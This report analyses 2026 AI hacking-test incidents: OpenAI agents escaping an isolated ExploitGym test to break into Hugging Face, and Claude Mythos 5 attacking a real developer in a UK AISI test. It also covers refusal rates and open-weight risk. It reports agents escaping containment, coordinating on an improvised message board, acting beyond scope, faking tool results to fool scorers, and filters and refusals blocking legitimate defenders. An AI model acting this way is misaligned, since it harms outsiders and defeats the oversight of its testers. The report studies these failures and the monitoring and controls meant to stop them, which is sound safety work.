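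Even for GPT-5.2, only 13 of 62 refusals on realistic sites came after an inspection that revealed a production website. In 18 of 800 runs across all eight models, the agent behaved as the researchers wanted by examining the site, recognising that it was real and declining.

The models could often recognise a real site when asked. The researchers showed each model its own run up to the first page it had fetched, and asked whether the site looked like a test system or a production one. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly identified the realistic sites as production in 85% of cases, although it had refused none of the tasks. The researchers conclude that models knowingly proceed against real systems. However, the result is better evidence that models can recognise a real site than that they did so while working, because a model may not have considered the question until it was asked.

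If agents checked their targets, dividing an attack into small steps would hide less. GTG-1002's government targets would be red, and an agent could decline to scan one without knowing the rest of the plan. The group's technology, finance and chemical targets would mostly be yellow, where the rule gives no firm answer. Some steps, such as analysing a file of stolen data, might not reveal the target.

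The red group would also cause serious over-refusal. The hospital technician works in healthcare, so an agent that followed the rule could never help her test her own server, however well she explained her request. Jones and colleagues call their categories a starting point. Anthropic's Specialized Access avoids the problem for critical systems by checking an organisation's authority in advance, so the agent doesn't have to guess.

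## OpenAI's closed security test that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test inside OpenAI broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and was relying on a closed environment to contain the agents. By contrast, people directed the GTG-1002 attacks and hid their purpose from the model.

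### Why developers test with safeguards off

To decide how strong a model's safeguards must be, a developer needs to know what the model could do for someone who got past them, and a test with the safeguards on can't show that. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 898 exploit-writing tasks in *ExploitGym*. It solved 120 with OpenAI's filters off and none with the default filters on. The filters blocked 88.2% of the attempts before the model used any tools, and stopped the rest while it was still examining the target.

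The trained refusals still applied. In the same study, GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks and refused 36. At its usual success rate, it would have solved about two of those 36. But if it tended to refuse the tasks it was most able to solve, its ability could have been much higher than its score.

OpenAI also seems to have weakened the models' refusals for the July tests. In its first public statement, quoted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI described the models as having "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

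### The test and its settings

The test was ExploitGym, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues had published in May. The agent has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit and prove that it worked by retrieving a secret string called a flag. The benchmark has 520 tasks on ordinary programs, 185 on Chrome's V8 engine and 193 on the Linux kernel.

The researchers had no working exploit for many of the benchmark's tasks, so some may have no solution. Agents also often captured the flag without using the intended flaw, as GPT-5.5 did for 90 of its 210 flags. Wang and colleagues therefore had AI judges read the record of each successful run and accept only exploits of the flaw named in the task.

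According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, the company ran ExploitGym in July without classifiers to block dangerous cyber work or a production system prompt telling the agents to stay within bounds. It also left out auto-review, the separate check on risky actions.

Isolation was meant to replace all of this. Each agent worked in its own container, a walled-off space on a computer, without direct internet access. Agents could install software only through an internal service that kept copies of public packages.

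Replacing refusals and filters with isolation is safe only if the isolation can withstand the model's full hacking skill. Nobody knows the extent of that skill until the test is over, and a model that is better at hacking is more likely to find a way out.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other 5% or so ran GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards OpenAI applies for customers. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. As they understand it, neither model was "helpful-only", meaning trained to comply with any request, so some trained refusals probably remained.

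### Warnings from May onwards

The agents' behaviour in July had precedents. This timeline follows OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | During training, agents that lacked files they needed probed the package service and began leaving each other notes there | No response reported |
| May 26 | Reached the internet and wrote to Hugging Face with other people's credentials | An OpenAI team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access |
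| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the package service during an ExploitGym run | OpenAI's responders investigated an alert and let the run continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the package service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted its cyber tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response reported |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cut off their access |
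| July 16 | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | Took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | OpenAI investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

The June 27 alert came two weeks before the intrusion. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

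OpenAI took the next warning more seriously. On July 5, its responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service, and over the next day closed the route the agents had used. But the leaders of the incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet early the next day.

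OpenAI didn't detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The July 19 alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face's announcement. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. By the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

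### The damage

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one production machine. They took credentials for several internal systems, some private data and four private code repositories. One agent altered a private repository and proposed merging the change into the company's code, but the change never reached production.

The Stack reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that the software it publishes was clean. That limited the harm considerably, because a tampered model or package could have spread to everyone who downloaded it.

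Along the way, the agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and stored stolen material in a stranger's account on another service. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator control of part of the research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

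### Causes

The missing filters made the incident possible, since the test would barely have started with them on. Weaker refusals are a less complete explanation, because models refuse requests and nobody had requested an attack on Hugging Face. The models were asked to exploit a given flaw in a test program, which was a legitimate request, and the instructions made clear that no other approach would count. To prevent the attack, the models would have had to refuse to take steps they had come up with themselves.

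The isolation failed because it depended on a package service that all the agents shared. OpenAI had not given the agents direct internet access, but the service had it, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in the service. Sharing it also broke the separation between agents, so a stuck agent could read what hundreds of others had discovered. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

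The slow response gave the agents time. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on June 27 and not resumed them until someone understood the message board, the July intrusion would probably not have happened. This would have required only a more cautious decision about an alert that people had already investigated, without any advance in training or security.

The fourth cause was that the models pursued a passing score by means nobody had asked for. Impossible tasks encouraged this. OpenAI's tests contain 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the board.

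OpenAI's training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that agents had probed their surroundings more as training went on.

### Stealing answers or fooling the scorer

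Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's first statement had described an attempt to steal the test's solutions. But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, so they already had the answers. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judges, and their written reasoning shows that they expected a judge to reject any flag obtained the wrong way.

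OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge, so the hundreds of agents that broke into a company were trying to get around a check that didn't exist. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

Better protection for the answers would have done little to prevent the attack, because the agents no longer needed them. Removing the impossible tasks would have addressed the problem more directly, but identifying them requires proving that a flaw can't be exploited, which is hard.

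Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, despite recognising in their reasoning that it was out of scope. Confusion about the limits of the test therefore doesn't explain the attack either. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

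The outside investigation also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, covered only seven agreed questions and couldn't query the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Their figures for motives and participation are therefore estimates, but they are the only ones that don't come from OpenAI.

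### Whether the production safeguards would have worked

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have detected the attack as unsafe. It gives three pieces of evidence:

- Its cyber classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers that models give in ExploitGym.
- With the system prompt and surrounding software from its products, models' tendency to compromise systems outside the test could fall by a factor of more than 100.
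- Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the recorded runs that OpenAI checked.

The first claim is believable, because the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts in the study by Wang and colleagues. Wijk and colleagues also think classifiers would probably have blocked many of the attack's steps, though they weren't asked to assess this. But a filter that blocks all of ExploitGym prevents an escape by stopping the whole test, so it doesn't show that OpenAI can separate the exploits it wants to measure from the ones it wants to stop.

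The second result is more useful, since a system prompt can forbid agents from leaving the test while still allowing them to take it. The result is still preliminary, and a hundredfold drop may not be enough when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents. If the number of attackers had fallen by the same factor, about seven of the 700 would have remained. Seven agents could hardly have organised the same campaign, but a single agent found both the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract files from the company's servers.

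Auto-review seems to fit this problem best because it judges an action just before the agent takes it. But OpenAI tested it on recordings. In a live run, a blocked agent can try something else, and these models were unusually persistent. OpenAI also doesn't report how many runs it checked or how many harmless actions auto-review would have flagged. False alarms matter a lot in a hacking test because almost every legitimate step looks dangerous.

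All three results support the narrower conclusion that ordinary customers were not using the models under the conditions that led to the attack. They don't show that the same safeguards would contain a persistent group of agents.

### The responders' blocked requests

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-based system for sorting alerts, according to the security news site SC Media. Its team then had to go through more than 17,000 actions to work out what the attacker had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the logs to leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

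The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. With its help, they finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. They ran the model on Hugging Face's own machines, which kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, from leaving the company.

Fortune (2026) reports that the blocked requests went to an unnamed model from a leading US company, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Hugging Face's description suggests that filters blocked the requests rather than the models refusing them, although news reports mention both blocks and refusals. If the models were Claude Opus and Claude Fable, the filters were probably stricter than Anthropic intended, since its policy for Fable classifies log analysis as benign.

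In the college competition, models refused none of the students' requests for log analysis. This seems to conflict with the present case, but the students' models were older, and routine logs contain far less attack code than the record of a large intrusion. Filters check the evidence an investigator pastes in as well as the question about it.

In its disclosure, Hugging Face complained that its own work was blocked while the attacker was bound by no usage policy. Willison suspects that restrictions meant to improve safety may be having the opposite effect. The incident is good evidence that filters can obstruct defenders in an emergency, but weak evidence about criminals' access to unrestricted models, because this attacker was running inside the company that had removed the restrictions.

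The investigators from METR and Redwood had the same trouble when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack. OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered with their work until the company switched them off for the investigation, a step Wijk and colleagues call crucial. The investigators could ask OpenAI in person, while Hugging Face's team was responding to an intrusion that had unfolded over a weekend.

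Verified access could solve this problem for defenders who arrange it beforehand. Anthropic now aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days, but the whole intrusion lasted only about two and a half days. Hugging Face instead recommends having a self-run model ready in advance, much as Cisco Talos does. This is easier for a company whose business is hosting AI models than for the hospital technician, who probably lacks the hardware to run GLM-5.2.

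Hugging Face did not say how many requests were blocked or estimate how much time it lost. The delay may have been short, since a capable substitute was available. It could have been harmful if the attacker had still been inside the network and the team had no substitute.

### Changes to test environments

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and five days later it stopped all use of the research model. It still plans to test hacking skill without filters that block cyber work, so isolation remains the main safeguard in place of refusals. The company has therefore tried to make the isolation hold even if any one part fails.

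OpenAI now requires high-risk agents to run inside virtual machines, which separate them from the underlying computer more thoroughly than ordinary containers do. Two independent sets of network controls restrict what the agents can reach, and OpenAI has barred them from both direct and indirect routes to the internet. It has removed the package service from this environment. It is also building tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in the isolation before an agent under test finds them.

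OpenAI has extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to training and testing. Before the incident, the monitoring focused mainly on employees' use of coding agents. The company calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

That would have helped only if somebody had acted on the alert, and on June 27 people investigated one and let the test continue. Under a new rule, staff have 30 minutes after a severe alert to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Previously, responders needed a reason to stop a test. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

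### Changes to training

Outside researchers doubt that better security alone will contain agents as they become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI is also trying to make models less likely to try to break out. It is adding more examples about unauthorised access and third-party harm to the early stages of training. During reinforcement learning, more of the automated graders will penalise unsafe behaviour, including attempts to exploit the graders.

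This should reduce accidental rewards like the one given for the copied library, but only where a grader notices the shortcut. OpenAI admits that acceptable shortcuts are hard to distinguish from unacceptable ones, because users often want an agent to find unexpected shortcuts. Fixing broken tasks would help too, but the company says it can't guarantee that every problem has a proper solution at the scale on which it trains.

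Other training targets the message board. OpenAI wants agents to be more resistant to messages from unverified channels. The research model had learned to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and OpenAI believes it carried this habit over to improvised channels.

OpenAI has also set thresholds for intervening in a training run when bad behaviour appears, but its report doesn't give their values. OpenAI now plans to run alignment tests on models it uses only internally. The research model behind most of the attack was one of these, so checks that OpenAI reserved for public releases would have missed it.

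## The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AI agents taking a hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers to measure the models' full skill. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had broken out of a closed environment that month to reach Hugging Face.

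The test was a single capture-the-flag challenge in a simulated network. The institute ran it 122 times across several models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

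In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack by tampering with software that its intended target might install. It searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that matched the theme of the exercise and chose one that belonged to a stranger. It submitted a malicious change and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who runs it, into approving the change. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. When the maintainer warned it, Mythos 5 replied, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The maintainer rejected the change, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

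Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) notes that the institute accepts that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour. The agents had a list of off-limits machines, but nobody had told them to stay off the internet, and their instructions encouraged them to try other methods if the first failed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute also said its test conditions don't reflect commercial use. That is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic's vetted partners also use Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers.

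### Rerunning the attack

A week after the discovery, the institute still didn't know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had simply mistaken them for characters, information showing that they were real should have stopped the attack.

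The institute tested this idea and published its findings on October 23 in a blog post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The method relied on compaction, which is used in long tasks because a model can take in only so much text at once. The software periodically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary.

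The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then applied up to 16 further edits, which added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as evidence against this. One edit placed the maintainer outside the authorised targets, and another added a warning that the attack would have consequences for real people.

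Starting from each version of the summary, the researchers either let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns or asked it a direct question about the maintainer or the limits of the exercise. When the model resumed the task, another AI system made up the responses from websites and tools so that nothing reached the internet.

They resumed the task with ten models, using every even number of edits from 0 to 16. They ran each model 25 times at each of these nine levels, for 225 runs per model and 2,250 in all. They counted a run as an attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

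The models continued the attack in 42% of the runs. Mythos 5 did so most consistently, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The edits did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked, and it still attacked in every run with all 16 in place. Yet after only about four edits, when asked, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But when they asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

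### Beliefs about the target

A model's answer to a separate question may not match what it concludes in the middle of a task, so the simplest interpretation, that Mythos 5 attacked knowing the maintainer was real, may be wrong. The researchers therefore returned to the 25 Mythos 5 runs with all 16 edits and questioned the model after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task.

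New evidence doesn't explain this shift. Opus 5 reviewed the output of Mythos 5's tools but not the model's reasoning. In 18 of the runs, it judged that this output was evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It found no evidence either way in six runs and evidence for a link in one.

Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers. In the most common kind, Mythos 5 took a file called CLAUDE.md in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was a planted AI character. The file holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, and many human programmers use such files. Mythos 5 also argued that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes that the exercise required the attack.

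Every invalid argument the researchers observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue the task. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain these arguments, since Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Claude models did.

Mythos 5's belief about the maintainer therefore seems more likely to have been a justification for the attack than its cause. The replays can't fully rule out a causal role, because the belief kept coming back during the runs, so the edits may never have removed it for long. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

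Anthropic reports that in four earlier incidents during its cyber evaluations, Claude believed it was in a simulation without internet access because testers had told it so, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In the institute's test, Mythos 5 reached the same false conclusion without being told.

An explicit order prevented attacks much better than facts did. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the fully edited summary, Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 runs instead of all 25. This may be because the edited summary still listed the malicious change among its next steps, which conflicted with the facts, and the order resolved that conflict. Three attacks in 25 runs is still a lot for a model directly ordered not to attack. But scope rules normally go in the system prompt or the user's message, where a model might give them more weight.

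### Refusing a request and holding back during a task

As with OpenAI's agents, nobody had asked Mythos 5 for the attack. A model can be good at refusing harmful requests and still be bad at holding back from attacks nobody requested.

Suppose the hospital technician asks an agent to test whether an intruder could get into her file-transfer server, and the agent finds no way in. If she then tells it to insert malicious code into the software maker's next update, it should refuse. But the agent may think of that plan itself, and it then has to reject the plan without a harmful request to react to.

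Anthropic's safety training seems to have taught Mythos 5 to refuse harmful requests much more reliably than to avoid harmful actions nobody requested. In Anthropic's own test, the model refused about 90% of malicious coding requests. When the institute asked about the attack on the maintainer, the model could also usually recognise that it was harmful. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of how Anthropic trained the model to confirm this. It would also help to test whether Mythos 5 refuses when a user openly orders the same attack on the same maintainer. If it refused the order but carried out the attack unprompted, refusing harmful requests and avoiding unrequested harm would clearly be separate abilities. The institute's questions only approximate that experiment.

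The benchmark by Jones and colleagues gives similar evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 refused none of the tasks aimed at real websites, although it could usually recognise those websites when asked.

Developers often show outsiders a summary of a model's reasoning written by a second model. In the institute's replays with such summaries, 15% to 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained text declining to continue. The researchers think the summarising model, rather than the model being tested, wrote this text. A program that searched for refusal phrases, like the one in the college competition study, could have counted it as a refusal even when the agent carried on with the attack.

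This kind of harm also falls outside remaining misuse potential, since the user here was a government testing body with no bad intent.

### A hundred other scenarios

The replays all start from the same point in one run, after the attack had begun. The researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether models would start such an attack. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts and named the targets that were in scope. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

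| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
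| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its instructions, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more skilled model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might well have attacked. Mythos 5 also mainly cited obstacles, such as failing to create an account, so its 60% could rise in an easier setting. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low as well, because 153 of its 200 runs hit the limit on text length before finishing.

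GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 rarely or never delivered malicious code in these scenarios, but they often continued the attack in the replays. Some of the difference arises because the replays counted preparations as attacks. The starting point probably matters too, since a model that takes over a half-finished attack only has to follow the plan, while in these scenarios it had to come up with one. If so, a model that continues a long task from a summary of an earlier stage can also continue a bad decision made in that stage.

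Models that attacked often treated outsiders as intended parts of the task. Some took a routine message from the user to carry on as permission to attack, though nobody had given permission. In the college competition, by contrast, students who said they had permission got more refusals.

### Better conduct or recognising a test

The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5. They also wrote much more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, 45% of its answers identified it as at least partly an alignment test.

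If a model notices that the websites in a simulated test are fake, it may attack because nobody can get hurt, which makes it look worse than it would be in real use. But it may hold back if it notices that someone is testing its conduct, and then it looks better than it would be in real use.

GPT-6 Astra's result has the first problem. In 89% of runs, Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. The rise from 7% for Sol to 32% for Astra may therefore overstate how much worse Astra would behave than Sol on the real internet. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) still treats the attacks as a concern. There is some reason to do so, because the attacks broke the rules of the exercise even if Astra thought the victims were fake. A model can also be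 wrong about what is fake, as Mythos 5 was when it dismissed a real person as simulated.

The newer Claude models' low rates could come from better conduct, from recognising the test, or from both, since both changed between one model and the next. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. The institute says it can't confidently attribute the low rates to better alignment.

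If Opus 5 never attacked when it recognised the test, and otherwise attacked at Mythos 5's rate of 60%, it would have had to recognise the test in roughly 98% of runs (1 − 0.01 ÷ 0.60) for recognition alone to explain its overall attack rate of 1%. That share is high enough to suggest that conduct improved at least somewhat, but it isn't proof, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

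For the same reason, comparing the runs in which a model voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't would settle little. The suspicious runs might also be the ones with the least convincing scenarios. Experiments that change the model's awareness directly would be more informative:

- **Tell Mythos 5 that its conduct is being tested.** If its attack rate fell to about 1%, awareness alone could produce the newer models' results. If it kept attacking, something else must have improved in them.
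- **Weaken the newer models' awareness.** Researchers with access to a model's internal activity could try to suppress the patterns linked to recognising a test. A jump in attacks would suggest that the good behaviour had depended on recognition, provided that equally large but unrelated changes to the model had no such effect.

Records of real work could help too, because models seem less likely to suspect a test there. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often its models showed awareness of being in a simulation during internal use. If newer models overstep less per task in real use, it would be hard to attribute the drop to models recognising tests. But measuring this depends on detecting the oversteps, and the researchers say Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning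 made its actions look acceptable.

### Testing without the live internet

Anthropic looked for such cases in its own records when it assessed the four earlier incidents. It scanned transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

In a further review on October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Working around a restriction is a failure of restraint, as in the institute's test, but these cases were much less serious than an attack on a stranger's software.

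Anthropic had already tried a narrower control, which its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described in August. A classifier watches for agents that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In the institute's test, internet access was deliberate, so it would not have been a useful warning sign.

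The institute has also stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber tests. iTnews reports that the institute is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and has searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

Cutting off the internet protects people outside the test even if a model shows no restraint. It also makes evaluators rely more on simulations, which makes it harder to tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results for this reason, and is now working to make its simulations more realistic.

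## OpenAI's gpt-oss and models run on the user's own computers

A developer can't switch off an open-weight model for every user, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a single evening in June, because the copies are on other people's computers. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a UK government analysis from July 2026, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness, choose who gets access or withdraw the model.

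The trained refusals remain, but a user who has the weights can often remove them, so the main limit on misuse is the model's skill. A refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk of releasing a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier open releases because their developers estimated the danger from how often the model refused unsafe prompts.

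### Training gpt-oss to hack

OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave two versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, extra training meant to make one as dangerous as possible in biology and the other as dangerous as possible in hacking. They had in mind a technically skilled attacker who could spend a million dollars or more on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

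OpenAI also made a version of gpt-oss with its refusals removed. This version refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general ability. In biology, refusals had hidden a lot of skill. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the biology-trained version beat human experts. The released model never refused the hacking tests, so refusals had not hidden any skill there.

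The main comparison was with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. A model got credit for a puzzle if it succeeded at least once in 12 tries.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | The hacking-trained version scored 3 percentage points below o3 |
| College-level hacking puzzles | o3 came first and the released gpt-oss second. OpenAI had used these puzzles in the hacking training, so it didn't score that version |
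| Attacks on five simulated networks | No model completed any of them without help |

OpenAI's two accounts of the network attacks differ slightly. The paper implies that models had some success when given hints, but the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that none solved a scenario even with hints.

The hacking training raised the model's score on professional puzzles by an amount within the margin of error, and other ways of improving its performance added four points at most. Most failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and dropped promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many tries, but doing so on a live system would probably attract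 attention.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the specially trained model was below "High" in both hacking and biology, and the company released gpt-oss. Before the release, it had asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

Wallace and colleagues say the added risk is small because gpt-oss was not very capable in absolute terms and other open models were about as good. They tested the second claim only in biology, where they compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In hacking, they compared it only with o3. The study is therefore decent evidence that gpt-oss was weak at hacking by OpenAI's standards, but it can't show whether attackers already had something as good.

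### What has changed since August 2025

I know of no reason to revise the verdict on gpt-oss itself.

Its wider claim, that every model OpenAI had evaluated was well below High in hacking, was out of date within a year. OpenAI now rates GPT-5.6 Sol as High and GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

Later results also weaken the finding that extra training adds little. In the *CyberFactory* experiments, security training roughly doubled a large Qwen model's score on CyberGym. The model and test were different, but the newer model could probably already manage the long tasks that gpt-oss failed, so it had more to gain from specialised training.

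Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach dangerous levels even if each one added little. They also expected that small open models might reach High if progress continued. Three Chinese releases then quickly raised the level of open models: GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August.

### Six to seven months behind

On October 16, 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated on its *Open-weight models* page that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking. It based the estimate on GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of hacking skill. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and models, so their estimates don't show that the gap has widened again.

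The gap also depends on the task. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The top level in this table means the model could run code of its choice or control which instruction the program ran next.

| Model | Weights | Average score, out of 16 | Tasks at the top level |
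|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 5.22 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |

GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, did better on this test than Opus 4.8, Fable's fallback model. That weakens the case for filtering exploit work on Opus 4.8 itself.

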